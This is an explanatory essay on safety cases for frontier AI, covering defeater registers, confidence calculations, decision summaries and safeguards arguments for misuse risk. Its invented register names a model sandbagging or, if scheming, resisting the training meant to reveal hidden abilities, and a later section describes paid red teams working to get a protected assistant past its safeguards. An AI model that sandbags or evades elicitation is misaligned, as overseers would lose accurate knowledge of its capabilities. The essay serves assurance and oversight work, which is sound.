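In the cyber template, for example, a reviewer might doubt that the testers got the model's best performance. The result "the model did not score above the pass mark" still stands, but "the model cannot score above the pass mark" becomes unsupported. The claims that rest on it, about the data analyst, conventional attacks and finally cyber risk as a whole, then lose support too. Even if the reviewer is right, all of these unsupported claims could still be true. An exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater,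 which directly denies a claim, so the claim is false if the defeater is true and true if the defeater is false.

Under this rule, a reviewer can block an entire safety case by raising a doubt in a single sentence, until someone examines the doubt. That gives reviewers a lot of power, but the alternative is to let developers release models while some doubts remain unexamined. People still have to judge whether a doubt is relevant to the node it points to.

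### What happens to a defeater

Suppose an internal challenger suspects that a practice network is harder to break into than a real one. She attaches this defeater to the side-claim that the practice network is no harder. The defeater is now **open**, and the top claim is unsupported.

The team compares the practice network with the networks of four water companies. If all four are at least as well defended as the practice network, the defeater is **refuted**. The argument stays the same, but the entry remains in the file with the comparison attached.

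If two of the companies have weaker defences, the defeater is sustained, and the developer has to rebuild the practice network and rerun the test. If volunteers then break in, the developer has to change the claim or the system. Once the developer has fixed the problem, it can mark the defeater as "addressed" under Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a description of the original fault and its repair, because the entry may otherwise make little sense beside the revised argument.

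The companies might also refuse to share the details. The developer then can't settle the question, but it may accept the defeater as a **residual doubt** if it can justify tolerating the risk, considering both likelihood and impact. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, an accepted defeater has the value "false", just as a refuted one does, so the top claim regains its support either way. Only the label and the written justification show whether the developer checked the practice network and found it fine or went ahead without being able to check.

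An accepted doubt needs a named owner who watches for new information and can reopen the question. Without one, everyone may assume that someone else is watching. The owner should have enough authority to act, so the junior engineer who maintains the file is usually not the right choice.

### Why keep a dismissed defeater

A refutation often depends on facts that can change. Suppose that in December the developer dismisses a doubt about elicitation because no public software improves the model's score. In April someone releases software that does. If the record still includes the doubt and the reason for dismissing it, the developer can search for "public software" and find which claim to re-examine. Otherwise the safety case will look as sound as it did in December.

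Deleting defeaters also hides how hard the developer looked for them. An outside reviewer who finds no mention of sandbagging can't tell whether the team investigated it for a month or never thought of it. She has to investigate it from scratch, as does a new employee after the original investigator leaves. Gohar and colleagues argue that rejected objections can be as informative as accepted ones, and that a dismissal needs an especially clear explanation so that reviewers can check it.

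Software for Assurance 2.0 can hide defeaters and show them again on request, so old disputes can be left out of the main document but kept in the record. There are reasonable arguments for leaving them out. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Some people also think evaluators should judge the finished argument independently of its developers.

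### Defeater Cards

In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed a standard form for these entries, called a Defeater Card. Besides an identifier, tag, type, version, date and status, it asks six questions:

- **What?** The affected node, a description of the defeater and its source.
- **Why?** The rationale, the underlying assumptions and the severity or potential impact.
- **Who?** The automated tools and the people involved, including their expertise.
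- **When?** The event that triggers the defeater, its frequency and the phase of the system's life.
- **Where?** The affected component and the operating conditions.
- **How?** Monitoring and mitigation, how reliable these are, their limitations and the risk that remains.

The form also has space for notes. The researchers based it on 46 papers about safety cases and related documentation, and on their own experience. Two researchers coded the papers independently and reconciled their differences. The group settled on 16 criteria, such as recording who found a defeater and what should prompt another look at it.

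Gohar and colleagues then filled in cards for a drone and for a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more covering seven systems. They haven't yet run a user study, so there is little evidence on whether other people would fill in the cards well or find more problems by using them. The cards are meant to be lightweight, but each has two dozen fields, which is a lot for a busy team with fifty defeaters.

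The drone card shows the risk of relying on a form. It attaches the defeater to claim C3.2, while the paper's text attaches it to G1.2. One of its fields describes delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, and another describes a problem in 15% of 100 missions, with no explanation of how the figures relate. The card also has no separate field for an owner, and Gohar and colleagues recommend recording contributors' expertise instead of their identities, to protect privacy. That is sensible for people who raise doubts, but whoever accepts a doubt on the company's behalf should have to sign for it.

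### The cyber template's defeaters in a register

*Safety case template for frontier AI* lists eight defeaters but doesn't work out answers to them. Suppose a developer enters them in a register while preparing to release a small, fairly weak model through its website and API. The register has nine lines because the template uses the label D8.2 for two different doubts. The doubts and suggested answers below come from the template, while the states and owners are invented. A real register would also name the person who holds each job.

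| Label | Doubt | Claim it threatens | Template's suggested answer | State | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2.1 | A novel attack could do its damage before monitoring catches it | The model poses no risk of novel attacks | None | Open | Head of threat monitoring |
| D2.2 | Developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down | The model poses no risk of novel attacks | None | Residual doubt | Chief security officer |
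| D3.1 | Some methods of attack are secret | The developer chose the right threats | Work with national cyber authorities | Addressed: an agency named a missing threat, which the developer then tested | Head of threat research |
| D5.1 | Testers may choose tasks that the model does badly on | The proxy tasks are adequate | Outside validation or a task standard | Addressed | Head of evaluations |
| D5.2 | Combined scores may miss some real abilities | The scoring is adequate | Outside validation or a task standard | Refuted: reviewers checked each task and found no hidden strengths | Head of evaluations |
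| D8.1 | Other people may keep their best prompts and tools secret | The testers tried hard enough | A cautious pass mark | Residual doubt | Head of elicitation |
| D8.2a | Attackers may have better training data than the testers | The testers tried hard enough | A cautious pass mark | Refuted: this attacker has $1,000 and no private data | Head of elicitation |
| D8.2b | Training on worked solutions may fail to bring out a hidden ability | The model is not sandbagging | None | Open | Head of alignment |
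| D8.3 | A sudden jump in ability may let a scheming model resist that training | The model is not sandbagging | Track how ability grows across the model family | Refuted: scores follow the trend of earlier models | Head of alignment |

With D2.1 and D8.2b still open, the developer can't yet claim that the cyber risk is acceptable. The record also needs to include the reason for each refutation, as D8.2a shows. That refutation holds for a data analyst with a small budget, but it would be wrong to copy it into the part of the case about nation states.

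Here are two of the entries in full, with the Defeater Card fields followed by two extra fields. All the details are invented.

| Field | D5.1 | D2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and type | Task selection; evidence | Shutdown incentives; context |
| Version and dates | 3; raised 2 November 2026, closed 27 November | 2; raised 4 November 2026, accepted 30 November |
| Status | Addressed | Residual doubt |
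| Affected node | Claim that the exploitation exercises are adequate proxies | Side-claim that the shutdown drill represents a real emergency |
| Description | Testers saw early scores before choosing the final exercises | Managers may delay a shutdown that costs the company money |
| Source | Internal challenger, using the selection log | Published template, then an outside reviewer |
| Rationale | Testers dropped 14 of 60 exercises. The model had solved 9 of those 14, but only 8 of the 46 they kept | The drill switched off a test copy that had no customers |
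| Underlying assumptions | The early scores were accurate | A real shutdown could last for days |
| Severity | High: every claim that relies on the score loses support | High if a novel attack appears |
| Automated tools | None | None |
| People's expertise | Penetration testing, statistics | Incident management, company law |
| Trigger | Any change to the exercises | Evidence of a novel attack using the model |
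| Frequency | Possible in every round of testing | Rare |
| Phase | Before release | After release |
| Component | Exploitation exercises | Emergency shutdown procedure |
| Operating conditions | Automated test with a human helping | Website and API with normal traffic |
| Monitoring and mitigation | An outside firm chose 60 new exercises without seeing any scores | The security chief can withdraw the model for 72 hours without approval. The company runs a live drill every quarter |
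| Reliability | The model solved 13 of the 60 (22%). Apprentices averaged 27 (45%), and the pass mark was 35% | In the first live drill, the model was offline four hours after the order |
| Limitations | The developer paid the firm | The model stayed offline for only ten minutes, so the drill cost very little |
| Residual risk | Another firm might have chosen exercises that suit the model better | The chief executive can restore the model after 72 hours |
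| Notes | The old exercises remain in the file | The reviewer wanted an independent body to control shutdowns |
| Owner | Head of evaluations | Chief security officer; the board's safety committee approved the acceptance |
| Look again | When the developer changes the model | 30 May 2027, or sooner if anyone overrules the security chief |

In the first entry, the model solved 17% of the 46 exercises that the testers kept and 28% of the original 60. Both figures are below the 35% pass mark, but this doesn't show that the selection made no difference, because the apprentices had attempted only the 46 kept exercises and nobody knew what the pass mark should be for the full set. The developer needed new results from both the model and the apprentices.

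The template applies the doubt to the whole claim about novel attacks, while the second entry attaches it to a more specific node. Barrett and colleagues attach a similar doubt to the side-claim about the shutdown drill, which makes it clearer what the developer has to improve. They also suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. The imaginary company did not go that far, but its entry at least records the compromise.

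### Which defeater to investigate first

A team can't investigate every defeater at once, so Barrett and colleagues would start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, then move to those that would force the biggest changes to the system or the case. Otherwise, a team might spend a month improving a test before discovering that it tests for the wrong threat. In this order, D3.1 in the register comes near the front, because a missing threat undermines the inference from the listed threats to cyber risk as a whole.

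For the remaining defeaters, they propose a score:

priority = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that an investigation will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is the team's estimate of the work involved. All three range from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

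Barrett and colleagues try this on two invented defeaters, with every weight set to 1. The first is that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks. With a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, it scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or about 1.38. The second is that managers won't follow the shutdown procedure. It scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85, so the team should investigate the first defeater before the second.

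The formula has a serious flaw, because it adds probability and impact when it should probably multiply them. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a report contains a mislabelled chart, and correcting it would have an impact of 0.001 and take an effort of 0.1. The chart scores about 9, more than six times as much as the unnoticed attacks. If the formula multiplied probability by impact, the chart would score 0.009 and the unnoticed attacks 0.1. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact values in their example are much smaller than the probabilities, and recommend testing different weights. Different weights could fix this example, but a doubt with no impact could still rank first if it were likely and easy to check.

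Impact is also defined a little oddly, as the benefit if the doubt turns out to be wrong, even though the probability is the chance that it turns out to be right. A team looking for a reason to stop a release would do better to estimate how much confidence would fall if the doubt were right. The ranking sets only the order of work. Under Assurance 2.0, a low-priority defeater still blocks the top claim until someone resolves or accepts it.

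### Does refuting a doubt raise confidence?

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it, but in their ranking method they assume that it rises above that level. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) likewise describes eliminative argumentation as a way to increase confidence by removing doubts one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby can be read either way. They say confidence should depend on the number and severity of the eliminated defeaters, but in the most common use of their method, confidence stays the same once the developer has dealt with the doubts.

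Much of the disagreement disappears once it's clear which doubts the original confidence already accounted for. Suppose a careful reader is 80% confident in a safety case, and 5 of her remaining 20 points of doubt come from a suspicion that the testers chose the tasks unfairly. If an investigation completely rules that out, her confidence rises to 80 out of 95, or about 84%. A less careful reader starts at 90% because he has never considered the problem. When he hears about it, his confidence drops to 75%, and the same investigation only restores it to 90%.

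Confidence in the safety case can also end up lower than it began, even after the developer repairs a flaw. If an outsider quickly found a serious flaw, a sensible reader will wonder what else the developer missed. Refuting a defeater also counts for little if the check was bound to refute it. Before running a check, the developer should be able to describe a result that would uphold the defeater.

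### Records that mislead

That last point matters because a developer can fill a register with doubts that it knows it can refute. Some advocates of eliminative argumentation express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. A developer that has eliminated 6 out of 10 could add 90 trivial doubts, eliminate those, and report 96 out of 100, with the same four doubts unresolved. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving out or misclassifying serious defeaters. They found published defeaters that amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which are easy to write and give nobody anything to investigate. Reviewers should ignore the total and read the few entries that are hardest to refute.

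A register is also weaker if it sits in an appendix with no links to the argument. The main text can then call a claim fully supported when an open defeater against it appears 80 pages later. Labels alone aren't reliable links. Besides the template's double use of D8.2 and the mismatched claim on the drone card, Barrett and colleagues use D1 and D2 for doubts that the template labels differently. A developer should link each entry to the exact wording and version of the claim it threatens, and mark the doubt beside the claim. If someone edits the claim, the owner should check whether the defeater still applies.

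Summaries for decision-makers can also leave out defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a diagram that covers at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. They suggest that a written statement could accompany it, and warn that a one-page summary must stay true to the full case. But those four ratings don't identify individual doubts, so an executive at the imaginary company could see "strong evidence" and never learn that the longest live shutdown lasted ten minutes. The summary should list every open defeater and residual doubt in plain words, with its owner and the claim it affects, even if that takes more than one page.

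## Stating how much doubt remains

An executive who has read the full list of open and accepted doubts will still want to know how likely the argument is to be right. That likelihood is the developer's confidence, and people easily confuse it with a probability stated in the claim. If a developer is 90% sure that the chance of a severe attack is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the 90% is its confidence in the argument, while the 1 in 10,000 is part of its claim about the world.

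Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the forecast. Even if the forecast is itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun, people can still ask how good the forecaster is. The comparison is limited because a forecaster can check thousands of past days, while nobody has thousands of past AI safety cases to check. Confidence in a safety case is therefore a judgement rather than a measured success rate.

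### A stronger claim or a surer one

A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from industrial safety, where standards grade systems by "safety integrity level". Assessors who are 90% confident that a system meets level 3 might, with some extra work, become 99% confident that it is better than the less demanding level 2.

A formula in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), helps in choosing between the two:

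overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a severe attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. A developer that is 90% confident in a limit of 1 in 10,000 can say only that the overall risk is at most 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900. If it is 99% confident in a looser limit of 1 in 2,000, the same calculation gives about 1 in 1,700. The looser limit is more reassuring because most of the risk in the first calculation comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong.

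The problem is worse for very strong claims. If a developer had 99% confidence in a limit of one in ten million, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary case, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 10,000. The developer would need 99.999% confidence for doubt about the argument to add no more risk than the limit itself allows. These figures assume a 1 in 100 risk if the argument is wrong, which is a guess, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But a developer that claims a tiny probability of harm should have to say what it thinks the risk would be if its reasoning failed.

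Other industries partly avoid this problem with standards. Those for car electronics and aircraft software set out how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much confidence is enough.

### Where the remaining doubt lies

Barrett and colleagues take three kinds of residual doubt from Assurance 2.0 and add a fourth. The examples here are from the cyber case.

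- Doubt about the logic: the conclusion may not strictly follow. The developer has dealt with every threat on its list, but it can't prove that the list is complete.
- Doubt about the evidence: a small weakness may affect many results at once, for example because the same team ran every test with the same software.
- Doubt about the reasoning in context: a step may be logically valid but rest on something untrue in this setting. A successful shutdown drill supports the claim about emergencies only if a drill resembles an emergency.
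- Doubt about the outside world: something beyond the developer's control may change, as when a water company dismisses its security staff.

The fourth kind matters a lot for AI. A developer can't settle it before release by working harder on the case, but can watch for the change afterwards.

Doubts also differ in how much risk they pose. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt "significant" if it alone poses too much risk, and the developer can't accept it as residual. A "minor" doubt is tolerable alone but not in large numbers. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be fine, but a hundred might not. Minor doubts are "manageable" if the developer has counted them and their total risk is acceptable. Doubts that would be harmless even in large numbers are "negligible". This scheme is sensible, but the developer has to estimate the risk before choosing a label, and Barrett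 and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for estimating it.

The label also affects the final confidence figure. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors either leave accepted doubts out of the calculation, as too small a risk to matter, or give each one a probability and include it. Two developers with the same doubts could therefore report different confidence, so a reader who is told "95%" needs to know whether that figure includes the accepted doubts.

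### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Suppose a claim needs n parts, all of which must hold. Let c₁ to cₙ be the confidence in each part, and let the doubt in each part be d = 1 − c. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways of combining them:

- Product: confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- Sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ), or zero if this is negative

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods, multiplying confidences and adding up doubts, on their seven-day shutdown claim. The argument for that claim has seven parts: the three stages (detection, revision and shutdown), a side-claim about the evidence for each stage, and a side-claim about delays. With made-up confidences of between 60% and 90% for the parts, multiplying gives an overall confidence of about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, and subtracting more than 100% leaves no confidence, so the second method gives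 zero.

They then asked what it would take to reach 95%. If all seven parts have the same confidence p, multiplying them gives p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 99.3%. Adding the doubts instead allows 5 percentage points in total, or about 0.7 per part, which also gives about 99.3%. One of the parts is the claim that managers will take a profitable model offline within a day, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would justify 99.3% confidence in that.

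Suppose instead that the developer has 95% confidence in each of the seven parts. The product is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, and adding the seven 5% doubts gives an overall confidence of at least 65%. A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment. With 50 parts at 99.3% each, the product is also about 70%.

Both methods assume that the claim needs every part. The product also assumes that the parts are independent, so that learning that one had failed wouldn't change anyone's confidence in the others. That is doubtful here, since the same people and budget may support detection and shutdown. Barrett and colleagues say that the sum assumes independence too, but Bloomfield and Rushby are right that it doesn't. If two doubts overlap, adding them counts the overlap twice, so the true doubt is smaller than the sum. With seven parts at 95% confidence each, the true confidence in the claim could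 be anywhere from 65%, if no two parts could fail together, to 95%, if they would all fail together.

A more awkward problem is that both methods penalise thoroughness. A developer that adds a missing side-claim will end up with lower confidence than a rival that overlooks it. Barrett and colleagues mention that assessors can adjust the result upwards to reward careful reasoning, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of opinion.

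### When the parts are not a chain

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use. The results were nearly always very low and hardly depended on what the argument actually was. Their new method starts with how the parts relate to each other. They illustrate it with three parts at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the parts relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
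|---|---|---|
| All needed, with unknown dependence | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed and independent | Product | 61% |
| All needed, each more likely once the earlier ones hold | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they overlap completely | Highest single figure | 90% |
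| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

The answer ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on the row, so picking the wrong row causes a far bigger error than putting a part at 85% when it should be 88%. For the seven-day shutdown claim, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product was right after all, because each stage depends on the success of the one before and the original estimates already accounted for that.

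Averaging is the row that needs the most care, because attackers can choose their route. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend averaging for arguments that divide a claim by hazard, as an AI safety case does when it goes through a list of threats. But if a developer is 95% confident about each of four independent threats, the average is 95%, while the chance of being right about all four is only about 81%. The 81% figure is the one that applies to a claim that the model enables none of the attacks.

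Independent lines of evidence can together raise confidence a great deal. Suppose a developer would be 95% confident that its model lacks an ability based on automated exercises alone, and 90% confident based on a trial with outside hackers alone. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

Now suppose both lines of evidence came from the same version of the model, and there is a 4% chance that a fault in that version hid the ability from everyone. That 4% is part of the doubt about each line, so the second line can't remove it. The combined doubt is then about 4.1%, which leaves confidence at about 96%, barely higher than with the exercises alone. Ten more trials on the same version wouldn't raise confidence above 96%, but testing a different version might.

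Bloomfield and Rushby handle this by multiplying the result by the assessor's confidence that the lines are diverse enough. At 90% confidence, 99.5% becomes 89.5%. The lower figure can't be right as a measure of belief, because the exercises alone gave 95% and the hackers found nothing to contradict them. It seems better to name the shared fault and estimate it directly, as above.

### Asking a panel of language models

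All these calculations need starting figures, and somebody has to guess some of them, such as the chance that managers would obey a shutdown order. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guessing repeatable with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

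Barrett and colleagues first checked the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the website's human forecasters, and the researchers report that it was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often things happened. The panel tended to be wrong more often when the copies of the model disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

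The panel then estimated the chance that each of the cyber template's eight defeaters holds. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model might resist the training meant to reveal its abilities. Across ten repeats, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

This consistency shows only that the same model gives similar answers when asked again, though Barrett and colleagues count it as a strength. Fifty copies of one model share its blind spots. The panel also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds, which favours copies that are slow to revise their answers as well as those that are better informed.

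The calibration check doesn't transfer easily either, because "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" lacks the date and definite answer that a Metaculus question has. Some attacks almost certainly stay secret, so 69% must mean something else, perhaps the chance that secrecy is bad enough to undermine the case, and another reader could interpret it differently. If we take the eight estimates at face value and treat them as independent, the chance that none of the defeaters holds is about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because they expect developers to fix most of these problems first.

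The seven similar figures also do little to help a developer decide what to fix. A developer would learn more from a panel that included people who have run a shutdown or designed a capability test. Barrett and colleagues suggest roughly this for now, using human experts, possibly with help from language models. The developer should settle the wording of the questions in advance, because otherwise it could keep rewording them until it liked the answers.

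### The dispute over numbers

Many safety engineers distrust attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. In the most detailed criticism, NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods. When they changed the inputs to the inventors' own examples, nine of the methods gave implausible results. They had no suitable worked example for the other three.

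One method scored a safety claim 0.80 when the evidence for all 21 hazards was good. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard very bad, the score fell only to 0.77, because the evidence for the other 20 was still good. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. In another method, an assessor with almost no trust in the list of hazards (0.1%) was still 86% confident that the system was safe, compared with 90% for an assessor with near-total trust in the list.

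Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method calculates confidence only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound. Assessors would have rejected a claim with terrible evidence, or a list that nobody trusted, before calculating anything. The method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so if assessors distrust the list, the result falls almost to zero, as it should.

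This answers the extreme examples but not the milder ones. If an assessor is 95% confident in the claims about 20 hazards and 70% confident in the claim about one more, and accepts all 21 claims as true, the average confidence is still about 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice the weak claim when they look at the individual figures, and perhaps they will. Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that different people using a method get similar results, that different sound arguments for the same system score about the same, and that systems with low scores have more accidents. Better formulas can't provide that evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer only worked examples.

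There is still a good case for stating doubt in numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about rubber seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that made disaster look very unlikely.

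Both sides could probably agree on a limited use for the calculated doubt. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on software for Assurance 2.0, rules out using it for the overall decision. Assessors use it to find the weak parts of an argument, compare arguments, and assess residual risks. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 85% raises the result from 17% to 25%. The 25% isn't reliable, but the increase suggests that better detection would be worth the effort. But a company that sets a pass mark of 90% gives its staff a reason to argue for a point or two more confidence in each part until the total is high enough.

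### Words instead of numbers

Ratings in words have these problems too. In their earlier paper on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a possible rule that combining 15 to 25 "high" ratings should give "medium". If "high" means 95%, the product of 15 such ratings is 46% and the product of 25 is 28%. If it means 98%, the products are 74% and 60%. "Medium" could therefore mean anything from 28% to 74%.

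People also use verbal scales inconsistently. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated conclusions on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same conclusion twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category, so a student who rated a conclusion "high" once might easily have rated it "very high" another time.

Stating confidence in words avoids the false precision of multiplying probabilities to three decimal places. The best compromise is probably a word with a published range, such as "high (90% to 97%)", and a sentence explaining why the confidence isn't higher. Readers can then use the ranges to estimate confidence in an argument with many parts, and they can check the reason given for the remaining doubt.

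### One page for the decision-maker

Besides four ratings, Barrett and colleagues recommend several practices for the summary that executives see. It should define words such as "system" and "unacceptable". It should state risks as a chance of failure, such as 10%, instead of a 90% chance of success, because the positive version encourages people to take risks. "Scientific agreement" should mean agreement among people with different incentives, so agreement among five colleagues who all want to launch doesn't count. The company should test the summary on readers like those who will use it, and someone other than its designers should run the test.

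They also suggest attaching a signed statement, an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby. In it, the evaluator explains why the judgement is sound and what evidence could disprove it, so signing it is harder than approving a coloured chart.

Suppose the imaginary company from the defeater register has since dealt with its two open doubts, by refuting the one about hidden abilities and accepting the one about attacks that outrun its monitoring. With invented figures, its page could look like this:

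| Item | What the executive sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release version 4 on the website and through the API for twelve months |
| Claim | The release adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage |
| Chance that the argument is wrong | 10% to 20%. This is the range of opinion among five assessors, two of them from outside the company |
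| Added risk if it is wrong | A guess: between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year |
| Added risk overall | At most 1 in 5,300 a year on the most favourable of these figures, and 1 in 480 on the least favourable |
| Main evidence | The model solved 22% of the exercises that an outside firm chose. The pass mark was 35% |
| Weakest step | Nobody can test the model on attacks that nobody has thought of |
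| Accepted doubts and owners | An attack may do its damage before monitoring catches it (head of threat monitoring). Managers may delay a shutdown, and the longest live drill lasted ten minutes (chief security officer). Outsiders may have better prompts and tools (head of elicitation) |
| Disagreement | One outside assessor would not release the model until an independent body controls shutdowns |
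| Reopen the case if | The company retrains the model or gives it new tools, a new kind of attack appears, or anyone overrules the chief security officer |

An executive who saw only the claim would think the added risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year. Once the doubt about the argument is included, the company can't promise a risk that low, even using its most favourable figures. If 1 in 10,000 a year is the most risk it is willing to add, it should strengthen the argument or restrict the release before going ahead, even though nobody has shown that the claim is false.

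## When the capability cannot be ruled out, or the case breaks after release

An inability argument can fail even if nobody shows that the model is dangerous. For example, a high score on undefended practice networks removes the evidence of inability but leaves open whether the model could help with a real attack.

Test results that can't rule out a dangerous capability undercut the inability argument, but a better test might restore it. If the results show that the model has the capability, they rebut the claim that it doesn't, so the developer has to change the model or rely on protections around it.

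A developer can use a safeguards argument whether tests found the dangerous ability or merely failed to rule it out, because it only has to show that the protections keep the risk below the limit even if the model has the ability. The developer still has to estimate how much harm the unprotected model could do, which is easier when testers have watched it succeed. If the tests were inconclusive, it is safer to assume that the model has the ability than to call it, say, 40% likely and multiply the risk estimate by 0.4, because the 40% would come from those same tests.

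### The change in 2025

Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific or technical background. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. The company had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protections, so it applied them.

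Anthropic's policy at the time favored this approach. As Anthropic describes it, a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if later tests put the model below the threshold. For the next threshold up, Anthropic still relied on an inability argument and concluded that Opus 4 did not need even stricter measures.

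OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as "High" in biology, but acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The agent beat the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs on questions about the practical knowledge that laboratory workers pick up by experience, but scored below the median expert on questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures. Seven specialists who tried it thought that it could cut days of research to minutes, but it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

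OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, but several small steps could together cross the threshold without any single comparison revealing it. Fortune (2025) quotes one defender of the decision, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. The following month, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

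The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that, within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all went from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities to saying that their best models might have them. The argument for release then depended on safeguards, which is what the post means by "load-bearing". The post judges that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their safeguards, though not a full safety case. It found that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own safeguards, and it considered xAI's claims doubtful. It also argues that the companies had never properly shown that the previous generation of models lacked these abilities. If that is right, safeguards were already necessary before the companies said they were relying on them.

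### Turning an attacker's effort into a risk estimate

The fullest public example of a safeguards argument comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer offers an AI assistant through an API and already knows that the assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice do great harm. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

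- Top claim: with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a set limit.
  - The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route.
  - While the safeguards and the company's procedures stay in place, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
    - The developer will correct the problem within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit.
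    - The developer's tests don't underestimate the risk over the next month.
    - The current estimate, looking a month ahead, is below the limit.
  - The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

The first sub-claim is an inability argument about every other route. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore still needs low scores on capability tests for the threats that those safeguards weren't built to stop.

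To estimate the risk from the known route, the developer measures three things, the first of which is the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each red team member has got answered after each hour of work, and grades the answers against those of an unprotected version.

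The second is detection, which Clymer and colleagues count as extra time. The developer tells the red team when it would have banned them, because actually banning their accounts would keep interrupting the test. It then adds to their recorded hours the time that a separate team needed to get a new account past the identity checks.

The third is capability. Tests on the unprotected version help experts to estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given number of days. If an attacker needs t days of work with the unprotected assistant, plus e days to get past the safeguards for the requests involved, then:

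chance with the protected assistant after t + e days = chance with the unprotected assistant after t days

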